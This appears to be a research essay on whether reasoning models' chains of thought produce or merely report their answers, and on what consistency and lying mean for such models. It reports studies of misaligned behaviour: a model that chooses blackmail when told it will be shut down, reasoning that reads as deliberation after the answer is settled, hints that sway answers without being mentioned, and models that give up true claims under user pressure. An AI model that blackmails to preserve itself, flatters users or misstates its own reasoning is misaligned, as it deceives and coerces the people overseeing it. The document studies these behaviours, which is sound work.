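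Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, since a small model may have to work out an answer that a larger one can recall. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on smaller models trained to imitate R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain of thought.

If the rest of a chain adds nothing, skipping it should not lower accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's answer. This kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half the tokens. So even when reasoning produces the answer, the chain seems to continue for some time afterward.

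### Whether "wait" means anything

Chains are full of remarks such as "Wait" and "let me reconsider". If a model writes them while its answer is fixed, they don't reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. They then selected the chains in which the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 chains met this criterion.

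Those confident chains contained 2.0 such turns per 100 steps, and the others contained 4.5. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the turns reflect real uncertainty, and write that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. The counts support a weaker claim, because the confident chains still had about half as many turns as the others.

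If a model reconsiders because its opinion has changed, a remark such as "wait" should come soon after a shift in the probe's reading, but the evidence for this is inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a 20-point shift as in other stretches of ten steps. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, the results for GPT-OSS were mixed, and the trends changed substantially with the window and shift sizes used. A "wait" is some evidence that the model was still undecided during the run, but it doesn't show when the answer settled.

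### The sentence that settles a problem

On multi-step problems, the model's answer often settles at a single sentence in its reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) recorded the forced answer after every sentence of a chain for three open reasoning models working on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They excluded chains where the model was right without reasoning, or where reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 points. Their results therefore cover only problems where reasoning helped a great deal, and can't show how common such problems are.

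They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS 20B, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, and the boundary came on average 43% to 68% of the way through the chain, depending on the set of questions. Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary only 13% to 23% of the way through. Sentences after the boundary left the forced answer almost unchanged, even when they appeared to challenge or recheck it.

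Before the boundary, many chains passed through other answers. When forced to answer at those points, the model gave these temporary guesses an average probability of 69%, but it later dropped them. Different runs of the same mathematics problem tended to pass through the same guesses. The typical overlap between two runs of GPT-OSS 20B was 0.71, where 0 means they shared no guesses and 1 means they shared all of them. Random sampling evidently leaves much of the route to an answer unchanged.

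Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning chains on a hard set of competition problems, each by between 1 and 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

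This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because altering the early part also meant removing the later part, where the model might have noticed the error. Corrupting the tail also changed 28% of answers, so the tail had some effect. Still, these chains mostly produced their answers, and did so well before the end.

### A readable answer need not be a decision

All of this assumes that a readable answer is the model's answer at that moment. One of Boppana and colleagues' examples shows the risk. They asked R1 what a short piece of Python 3 code would print. The probe gave the highest probability to the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the choices. At step 38, R1's chain mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the chain and the probe changed to another answer. Someone who had stopped a few steps earlier might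 have reported that R1 had settled on an answer.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) raises a more basic problem. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. If a probe decodes "Alice" at that point, it may be detecting the next word rather than the model's opinion about the answer. A model reasoning about a question with several candidates will name most of them, so there are many places where a probe's result could be misread this way.

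They trained two probes of the same kind at the same positions, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and the other to predict its final answer. The test used artificial puzzles with several candidates. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate (a distractor), in correct solutions where the right one had not yet appeared. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes scored:

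- 0.966 for the candidate about to appear, where guessing would score 0.234
- 0.221 for the final answer, where guessing would score 0.186

Subtracting the guessing rates leaves 0.732 and 0.035, a gap of about 0.70. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.867 and 0.240.

The probe could read the final answer only when Qwen3.5-4B was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 18%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. An experimenter who tested only the last token before the answer would have seen what looked like a firm decision.

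A weak probe could also produce a low score, so Han and colleagues tested the probe by adding an artificial trace of the correct answer to the activations. With the trace at full strength, the probe identified the answer 98% of the time. At a tenth of that strength it scored 32%, still clearly above its 22% on the unaltered activations. The probe could therefore detect a modest signal of that form, though it could have missed an answer that the model stored in some other way.

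Han and colleagues produced these chains by switching off the models' thinking mode and asking for written working in the reply. When they tested a model with thinking on, the result reversed. They ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions and used an attention probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used, applying it wherever the next option mentioned in the chain differed from the final answer. At one layer, the probe for the next option beat a simple baseline by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63. A deeper layer gave much the same result.

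On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was not just detecting which option was correct. It also beat its baseline by 40 points where the chain had not yet mentioned any option by letter, which means it can't only have been copying recent text. These results are good independent support for Boppana and colleagues' claim that answers to MMLU questions are readable early in the chain.

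Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions, the probe and the thinking mode all changed together. Their attempt at a matched comparison failed because some of the probes did not train properly. A natural but untested guess is that Qwen3-8B could recall many of the MMLU answers, whereas a model has to work out the answer to an artificial puzzle.

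Even the strong reading in Qwen3-8B does not prove that the model has made a decision. A decision should influence what the model does next, and *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes that probes can reveal information a model has available without defining its current preference. A decision should also be hard to undo. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied models that reason in activations without writing words, and concluded that "early readability does not imply irreversible commitment". R1's reversal about Python is an example of a model changing its answer in ordinary text.

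Some answers that can be read from a model's activations do affect its behaviour. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the direction corresponding to the answer token from models' activations. For one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases. The highest figure was 55%, for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on another set of questions. The results varied widely by model and task, so one can't assume that a given probe has found a signal that affects behaviour.

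Han and colleagues also tried steering, but drew no conclusion from it because the method failed a check. Pushing the activations towards a different candidate just before the answer changed none of 400 answers. In a later exploratory test on Qwen3.5-4B, they replaced the activations at one layer just before the model named a candidate with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. They warn against reading much into the 0.5% figure because they had not fixed in advance how large an effect would count. The test at least illustrates how the next word can change while the conclusion stays the same.

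### Rerunning the rest of the chain

Letting the model continue repeatedly from the same point and counting its final answers measures the continuation distribution, o_t, without interpreting a probe. When Bigelow and colleagues swapped tokens in finished responses in 2024, they obtained a separate distribution of answers for each likely token at each position. Averaging these distributions, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, gives o_t.

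A forking token is one where swapping in a likely alternative leads to very different outcomes. The alternative has to be likely because inserting a random word would disrupt almost any text. Some forking tokens were names and dates, but others looked trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the most common answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

Here is an invented series for a chain of 40 tokens that ends in "no".

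| Tokens kept | Continuations that end in "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 21 | 10% |
| 30 | 8% |
| 40 | 0% |

The fork is at token 21, where the model writes "so" with probability 0.75 or "but" with probability 0.25. The share of continuations ending in "yes" is 90% after "so" and 10% after "but". The average is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70, which is why the curve stays at 70% until then. In this run, the model wrote "but". If the last 19 tokens read like open-minded deliberation, most of that is performative, although the run had no settled answer to report at token 20.

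A probe or a forced answer could give a very different result for the same chain. If forced to answer after 20 tokens, the model might output "yes" with 95% confidence. An observer might conclude that the answer was settled, although 30% of continuations from that point would end in "no".

Measuring a curve like this takes a lot of computation. With 30 continuations per position, an estimate of 70% has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points, so a flat stretch looks jagged. In *Forking Fast* (2026), Bigelow and colleagues use a faster method that first finds abrupt changes in the counts, then averages neighbouring positions between those changes. Pooling tokens 11 to 20 in the example would give 300 continuations and a standard error of 2.6 points. Averaging across the fork, from token 16 to token 25, would give about 40%, which is not the curve's value at any position.

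When Bigelow and colleagues took 30 continuations at every fourth token, smoothing helped as much as collecting 3.3 times as many samples. At the largest forks, however, it did slightly worse than the raw counts, and sampling only every 16 tokens mostly missed the forks. They disclose that an autonomous AI agent called Silico produced the research and the first draft of the paper under human direction, so an independent replication would be useful.

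Bogdan and Macar prefer to resample after each sentence, partly because a chain has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. In *Thought Branches*, they and their colleagues used this approach to test whether the reasons in a chain lead to the decision. Deleting a sentence just once can mislead, because the model may write the same thing again a few sentences later. They therefore resampled until the content stayed out of the chain, and called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience.

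In one experiment, a model learns that its company will shut it down and finds material it could use for blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared from its reasoning after about one to four attempts to remove them, and their removal hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had more effect. A chain of thought can therefore produce a decision even when the reason it gives has little influence on that decision.

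Some answers don't depend on a single decisive step in the reasoning. In another experiment, researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, each with a chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the opening sentences of that chain after the same question without the hint, and let the model finish the reasoning 100 times.

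The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and their slides for *Thought Branches* describe it as having no single pivot point. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices about what to recall and when to stop checking. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains with a hint. They call this nudged reasoning. The hint favoured one answer before the chain began, but much of its influence passed through the reasoning.

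### Recall, multi-step problems and close calls

Whether reasoning produces the answer or reports one already held depends on the type of question. When a large model can recall the answer, its chain of thought mostly reports it. The MMLU-Redux evidence agrees with Han and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B, and with the tool decisions that Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict before the first reasoning token. These cases support the prior-disposition view most strongly, though a probe's reading alone doesn't show that the early state is a belief.

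On multi-step problems, the chain of thought mostly produces the answer. This counts against the prior-disposition view and, less obviously, the distribution view. If nearly every run of a hard sum reaches the right total, the distribution view implies that the model was nearly certain of that total from the start, before it could give it. A defender could reply that this near-certainty is only a disposition to believe. On the simpler single-run view, the model comes to believe the total at about the sentence where it works it out, and the rest of the chain adds little.

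Close calls, where runs split, are the hardest type and matter most for choosing between the views. The best evidence comes from another part of *Thought Branches*, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The experimenters picked eight prompts on which its answers varied, averaging 46.3% "yes". They sampled 500 chains for each version of a prompt, continued each chain once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate how much each kind changed the chance of "yes".

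Sentences that called the candidate overqualified made a "no" much more likely. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the answer was already settled by then. So when the answer to a question varies from run to run, what the chain of thought happens to mention helps determine the answer.

The starting state also mattered. Changing only the candidate's name, to suggest a Black woman or a White man, led Qwen3-8B to raise different points about the same CV. Differences in which kinds of sentence it wrote accounted for an estimated 77.5% of the resulting difference in decisions, on average. The model seems to have started with a tendency to raise certain considerations more than with an answer. That is a disposition, but not obviously a belief that the candidate deserves an interview. These results come from one small model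 and eight prompts.

Deciding this last type would require tracking a probe and o_t together over many runs of one split question, which none of these experiments did. One could take a yes/no question that ends in "yes" in 70% of runs, sample 50 chains of thought, and after every sentence record the probe's reading, the forced answer and the endings of 100 continuations. The probe should be an attention probe trained on other questions, with a second probe for the next option mentioned, as in Han and colleagues' design.

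The activations at a given point contain no information about random draws that have not happened yet. No probe can therefore predict the ending better than o_t does, and a reading of 95% at a point where o_t is 70% must be picking up a leaning that the rest of the chain can still overturn. Several results are possible:

- The probe might start near 50% in every chain and move only when o_t moves. The reasoning would then be producing the answer, as the single-run view expects.
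- It might start near 70% in every chain and follow o_t from there. The distribution view would then have an internal state to point to, though so would a version of the prior-disposition view that treats the belief as a propensity.
- It might read "yes" with high confidence from the start, including in the 15 or so chains that end in "no", and keep that reading after o_t had fallen close to zero. This would be the best evidence so far that a run can state a conclusion the model does not believe.

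The experimenters should then change only the activations on the prompt, along the direction the probe found, and check whether o_0 changes. With 40 sentences per chain, the main measurement would take 50 × 40 × 100 = 200,000 continuations. At 500 tokens each, that is 100 million tokens, about 6% of the 1.77 billion that Bigelow and colleagues collected for *Forking Fast*.

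## When disagreement between runs is an inconsistency

When run 12 of the invented example ends in "no" and run 13 ends in "yes", one of them is wrong. A wrong answer alone does not show an inconsistency, which is a fault in what one believer holds at one time, as when somebody believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not. Two people who disagree about tomorrow's weather are not inconsistent, and neither is someone who expects rain on Monday and changes her mind on Tuesday after reading a new forecast. Whether the 70/30 split is an inconsistency therefore depends on who the believer is and what it believes while the runs disagree.

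### Three verdicts on the split

On the single-run view, runs 12 and 13 disagree as two doctors might, and neither has contradicted itself. A user who sees both answers has a reason to doubt each, but an inconsistency has to occur within one run. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the term "external inconsistency" for an answer that contradicts the model's own earlier statement in the same dialogue. A run that concluded "no" with 90% confidence and then advised the user to bet on "yes" at even odds would be inconsistent in a similar way.

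This verdict may seem too lenient, since a model could keep giving opposite answers without ever being inconsistent. A defender can reply that such a model is unreliable, which is also a serious fault, though not a fault in anyone's beliefs.

On the distribution view, the split expresses one moderate credence, and a credence of 0.70 is no more inconsistent than a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. The shares for a single prompt always add up to 100%, so no single split can break the rules of probability. An inconsistency would have to be between the model's credences on related questions. Suppose the user also asks whether the opposite claim is true, and 45% of those runs end in "yes". The two credences, 0.70 and 0.45, add up to 1.15, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the claims is true.

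Philosophers often use betting to explain what is wrong with such credences. Someone with these credences should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and 45 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false. If she buys both, she pays $1.15 and gets back a dollar, so she loses 15 cents whether or not the claim is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a person's credences allow no Dutch book if and only if they obey the rules of probability.

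The prior-disposition view allows two verdicts. If the model already believed "yes", the 30 runs that ended in "no" are performance errors, like saying 54 when you know that 7 × 8 is 56. The belief is consistent, but the output sometimes fails to express it. Smolin and Wilder consider a case of this kind, in which a model gives an event a probability of 60% but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. They found that weaker models' conflicting responses can sometimes be interpreted as coming from one belief, which the model converts into numbers differently for different prompts.

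People usually correct a slip when someone points it out, so a minority run in which the model argues for "no" over several pages and then defends that answer does not look like a slip. The model may instead have had no belief beforehand, which a forced answer of 0.55 makes plausible. In that case, the runs did not contradict any earlier belief.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether models' credences on related questions were consistent with each other. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session, so no run could see the other answers.

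They measured incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. In one especially incoherent set of forecasts, the probability was 0.4000 for a stock return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a ticket on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range gains 0.0334 whatever the stock does. Divided across the three bets, the gain is about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

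GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, at 0.2 cents per dollar, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 19.9 cents. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. But perfectly coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate, such as a forecast that every stock is certain to rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

Andrews and Sarkar also averaged GPT-OSS-120B's answers over up to five runs. Averaging should have removed much of the incoherence if random sampling had caused it, but it helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. The incoherence therefore comes mostly from something the runs share, and on the distribution view, it would be an inconsistency in the model.

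When a single query asked about all 14 events, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. On the single-run view, only this version of the test examines a single believer, which passes, while the 14 separate sessions are 14 believers whose opinions don't fit together. On the distribution view, the incoherence across separate sessions still counts against the model, because a list of other questions is no evidence about the stock and should not have changed the model's credences. A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% is no evidence either, yet it made the separate forecasts significantly less coherent.

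The model may still have beliefs about stocks. As *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out, a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs whose probabilities are not fully consistent. Most people's beliefs are probably inconsistent in this way.

### Whether a model ought to be consistent

These verdicts hold only if consistency is a standard a language model should meet. A toaster can't be inconsistent, because no standard of rationality applies to it. In *Are language models rational?*, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues call such things arational and reserve "irrational" for believers who fall short of a standard that does apply to them.

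They argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational. Its internal states serve to match the text people write, which is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduced those contradictions would be working well. Further training can give the model another purpose. If human raters reward truthful answers, the internal states also come to serve the purpose of producing truths. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model with that purpose ought to avoid them.

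One objection, raised in the paper itself, is that raters can only reward what they believe to be true. But developers of reasoning models often reward answers that software has checked against a known solution, which ties the reward more closely to the truth. So if the argument works at all, it should work at least as well for reasoning models.

For degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues first need to say what a model's credence is. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compare the probability that it assents with the probability that it dissents:

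credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If a model gives a probability of 0.44 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.36 to "no" and its equivalents, and the remaining 0.20 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55. The definition does not force the credences in p and in not-p to add up to 1. If they don't, the fault is in the model, not the definition.

For a reasoning model, the formula could give either of two numbers, which in the invented example are 0.55 for instant replies and 0.70 for replies after reasoning. Defenders of the prior-disposition view and the distribution view could therefore both accept the definition and still disagree about the model's credence.

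Credences should obey the rules of probability, again because they aim at the truth. The Brier score measures how far credences are from the truth by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in p and also 0.6 in not-p. Whichever is true, its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the score would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is closer to the truth in either case. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that score better whichever claims are true.

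Hofweber and colleagues apply these norms only to beliefs a model has at the same time. Norms for changing one's beliefs require a notion of evidence, which they think is missing for current language models. On their account, a run whose credence in "yes" rises from 0.55 to 0.90 violates no norm, as long as its credences are coherent at each point. This view of evidence seems too strict when a model works through a medical file or a set of measurements in its prompt, since those look very much like evidence.

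### People who guess twice, and people who half believe

People also give different answers to the same question. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and one made three weeks later gave about a third.

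Vul and Pashler concluded that a guess is something like a sample from a range of possibilities in the person's mind. This is a good parallel for the distribution view. If someone says 30% today and 40% in three weeks, having forgotten her first guess, few people would accuse her of inconsistency. They would if she gave both figures in one breath as her best estimate. Separate runs are more like the guesses three weeks apart, because no run remembers another. (The parallel isn't exact, since a person changes in three weeks and the model's weights don't.)

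Other people have no settled belief to sample from. In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Eric Schwitzgebel discusses people who have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief. One is a man who gradually forgets an acquaintance's surname that he once knew well. Years later, he may fail to recall it when asked, recall it on another day, and recognise it at once in a list. Schwitzgebel argues that neither "he believes it" nor "he doesn't" is quite right, and he says the same about people who profess racial equality but often act otherwise. An accurate account of the man would describe what he can and can't do.

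On this view, the model in the invented example is in between believing "yes" and not believing it, because it is disposed to conclude "yes" in most runs and to conclude "no" and argue for it in the rest. The model is not inconsistent, because it has neither of the two beliefs that would contradict each other. There is no fact about what it really believes beyond how it answers, what it bets on and how easily it changes its mind.

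This differs from assigning a credence of 0.70. A person who is 70% sure of rain has a definite attitude, so she will pay the same price for a ticket every time. Someone in between might pay 90 cents one time and 10 cents another. The runs in the example vary like this, so the in-between description fits them better than a steady credence does.

Some research suggests that the lack of settled belief goes much further than close calls. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used branching dialogues to try to talk models out of claims from science, history, geography, biology and mathematics that people rarely give up, because so much else they believe depends on them. Most models failed to maintain a stable view of the world. Some recent ones resisted for longer but also eventually abandoned important commitments.

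A model that can be argued out of basic geography may still have believed it beforehand, since beliefs can be lost under pressure. People have given up true beliefs after long interrogations, and chatbots may also give way because their training rewards agreeing with the user. A model that gives the same answer in every fresh run and abandons it only after many hostile messages has at least some of the dispositions of a believer, and more than a model whose answer varies without any pressure.

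Stability also varies from claim to claim. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a median stability score of 0.88 for claims about where cities are and 0.71 for claims about what medicines treat. When a model gave claims the same probability, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. Two claims can therefore have the same credence but differ in how settled they are, as one would expect from Schwitzgebel's account. The differences between subjects also count against concluding that models have no settled beliefs about anything.

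### The martingale condition

The norms so far concern beliefs at a single time. A stricter test compares a model's credence before reasoning with its credences afterwards. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has an infection and orders a test. She expects a positive result with probability 0.4, which would raise her credence to 60%, and a negative result with probability 0.6, which would lower it to 10%. The average credence she expects to reach is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, the same as her current credence.

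This follows from the law of total probability. If E_1, E_2 and so on are all the things she might learn, exactly one of which she will learn, then:

P(infection) = the sum, over i, of P(E_i) × P(infection | E_i)

The left side is her present credence. If she will adopt the credence P(infection | E_i) in response to each E_i, the right side is the average credence she expects to have later. A coherent reasoner's present credence therefore equals her expected later credence. Statisticians call such a quantity a martingale. If the doctor expected to end up at 40% on average, she would already have a reason to raise her credence from 30%.

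The condition does not apply when someone expects her later opinion to be a poor response to the evidence, because she then has no reason to adopt it early. For example, someone who expects a salesman to convince her that a car is a bargain need not believe it now.

The continuation distribution, o_t, always meets the martingale condition, because the averaging rule it obeys from token to token is the law of total probability applied to the event that the run ends in "yes". A model that ignored the question and picked its answer at random would also meet the condition. So tracking only o_t can't reveal an incoherence, however badly the model reasons.

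Credences measured by forced answers or stated confidence can be inconsistent before and after reasoning. In the invented example, the forced answer before reasoning gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and the mean credence afterwards is 0.66, so reasoning raises the model's credence in "yes" by 0.11 on average.

The gap is larger with forced answers throughout. A model forced to answer at the end of its chain normally repeats its conclusion, so in 70 runs the last forced answer is close to 1, and in the other 30 it is close to 0. The average is about 0.70, which leaves a gap of 0.15. Forced answers would meet the condition from beginning to end only if f_0 equaled o_0, meaning that the model's instant answer matched how often it would reach "yes" by reasoning.

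### Learning by thinking

Someone who multiplies 37 by 48 also ends with a very different credence about the answer from the one she started with, and nobody would call that a fault. The standard theory of probability does not allow for this kind of learning, because it requires certainty about every mathematical truth from the start. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

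Ian Hacking answered him the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. Hacking proposed to count a claim as possible for a person as long as she doesn't know it is false, even if a proof would rule it out. She can then reasonably be unsure about the product of two numbers or about a theorem. When she works it out, she can change her credence without having observed anything new.

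Hacking's limited reasoner can still meet the martingale condition. Before multiplying, she might notice that the product ends in 6 and lies between 1,200 and 2,000, which leaves 80 candidates. If she has no reason to prefer any of them, her credence in 1,776 is 1/80. She expects the calculation to raise her credence in one candidate to nearly 1 and lower the others to nearly 0, but she doesn't know which one will rise. Weighted by her current credences, the average credence she will reach in 1,776 is still 1/80. But an observer who makes her repeat the calculation 100 times will see her credence in 1,776 rise to nearly 1 almost every time.

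The martingale condition concerns what the reasoner expects, but 0.66 is an average that an observer calculated from 100 finished runs. Before it reasoned, the model may have had no way to know that its reasoning would tend to favour "yes". If so, the rise from 0.55 to 0.66 is ordinary learning by thinking. The rise would be a fault if the model could already predict it, had no reason to distrust its reasoning, and still gave 0.55.

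A pattern over many questions can distinguish between these cases, though a gap on one question can't. Suppose a model's credence usually rises when it starts above 50% and falls when it starts below. The starting credence was available to the model before it reasoned, so it could have used the pattern to correct itself.

### When first impressions harden

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for this pattern, which they call belief entrenchment. For each question, they compared a model's credence before and after a stretch of reasoning and fitted a straight line:

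change in credence = M × starting credence + constant + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. It should be about 0 for a reasoner who meets the condition. If questions that start at 0.70 end at 0.75 on average, and those that start at 0.30 end at 0.25, the changes are +0.05 and −0.05, so the slope is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.

The study tested six models on forecasting questions, disputed opinions from an internet forum, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. The average for a single reasoning step was 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for disputed opinions. Prompting the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with no prompt. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model, and all nine of its chain-of-thought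 scores were positive. Beyond this, the study did not systematically examine models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

A positive score can mean that the model was underconfident at the start or overconfident at the end. If a model assigns 60% confidence to first impressions that are right 80% of the time, reasoning that raises its confidence to 80% will produce a positive score and better forecasts. In the forecasting results, however, set-ups with scores further from 0 tended to be less accurate, which suggests that much of the increase in confidence was unjustified.

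How the experimenters measured belief is a greater concern. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. Its estimates agreed fairly well with those of other models and two people, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. But all of these judges saw only the text. As the work on performative reasoning showed, a model can be sure of its answer while its chain still reads as if it were undecided. A judge might then score the opening at 0.60 and the ending at 0.90 even though the model's own credence never changed. Repeating the study with forced answers or a probe would help to show whether the model becomes more confident as it reasons or is confident from the start and only expresses it later.

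Departing from the rules of probability is not always harmful. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to update on new evidence. Some came close to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a credence, while others seemed to follow a heuristic learned in training. The heuristics often did better on practical tasks. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' initial probabilities were wrong, since applying Bayes' rule correctly to wrong probabilities carries the errors forward. This is compatible with Joyce's proof. The proof shows that some coherent set of credences would do better than an incoherent set, but not that a model can reach it by updating its own credences.

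Reasoning models can follow Bayes' rule when given the figures. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds of fictional proteins, gave models the starting probabilities and a series of measurements, and compared their conclusions with the correct ones. Without reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the right probabilities exactly in the simpler worlds and stayed consistent over more than ten measurements. The entrenchment scores are a reason to doubt that a model applies the rule to its own opinions when nobody has given it a starting probability.

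### Answering the same question again and again

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tests the martingale condition, but without any chain of thought. The researchers had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times within one context. Before each new answer, they recorded the exact probabilities the model gave to the options. The earlier answers were only the model's own draws and added no new information about the question, so a coherent model's probabilities should stay the same on average.

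The condition holds automatically for o_t because the continuation distribution always concerns one event, the final answer of the run. It is not automatic in this experiment, where "the first answer is B" and "the sixth answer is B" are different events, and a model can give them different probabilities. For Llama on a set of common-sense questions, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers before settling. Starting the list with five answers from separate, ordinary queries removed most of this drift, as did fine-tuning the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones.

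Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't reach immediately, but the accuracy figures give some reason to doubt this. On the common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked normally, but estimates from its long lists of answers were right only 50% of the time. When the lists started with five independent answers, accuracy returned to 78%. Without those answers, the model may have settled into writing a certain mixture of letters rather than forming an opinion about the question. A steady average is also, as they acknowledge, necessary but not sufficient for a martingale, and a model could have one while being consistently wrong.

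## When a reasoning model's statement counts as a lie

A person who says something false has made a mistake if she believes it, and may have lied if she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains that on the most common definition, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made with intent to deceive. Silence is not a statement, so nobody can lie by omission. The entry also notes that several philosophers have argued against requiring an intent to deceive. For example, a witness who denies something the whole courtroom has just watched on video seems to be lying, even if he expects nobody to believe him.

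A reasoning model's statement can be a lie only if it conflicts with what the model believes. The single-run, distribution and prior-disposition views often attribute different beliefs to the model, so they also differ on which statements are lies.

### Saying what one half believes

The usual definition suits a speaker who is sure that her statement is false. Marsili (2019), in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, extends it to unsure speakers by defining a lie as an assertion that the speaker thinks is more likely false than true. In his example, Kermit has a credence of 0.25 that there are chocolate cookies. If Kermit says that there are some, he lies, even though he isn't certain that there are none. *Lying more or less* calls this partial lying and points out that it is easier to deny than saying something one firmly believes to be false. Jung (2026), in *Gradual Lies*, argues that lying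 itself comes in degrees, because a speaker's credence and her commitment to what she says both come in degrees.

In the invented example, the model's credence in its 30 "no" answers is 0.90 on the single-run view, 0.30 on the distribution view and 0.45 on the prior-disposition view. Under Marsili's condition, all 30 answers are therefore insincere on the last two views, even though nobody pressured the model and its reasoning in each run led to "no".

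This is hard to accept. A defender of the distribution view could return to the older definition, because a credence of 0.70 that a statement is false may not amount to believing that it is false. She could also require an intent to deceive, which a run that simply reasons its way to "no" does not have. Both replies avoid the accusation of lying without explaining why the belief in the definition should be an average over runs.

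### How the MASK benchmark decides that a model has lied

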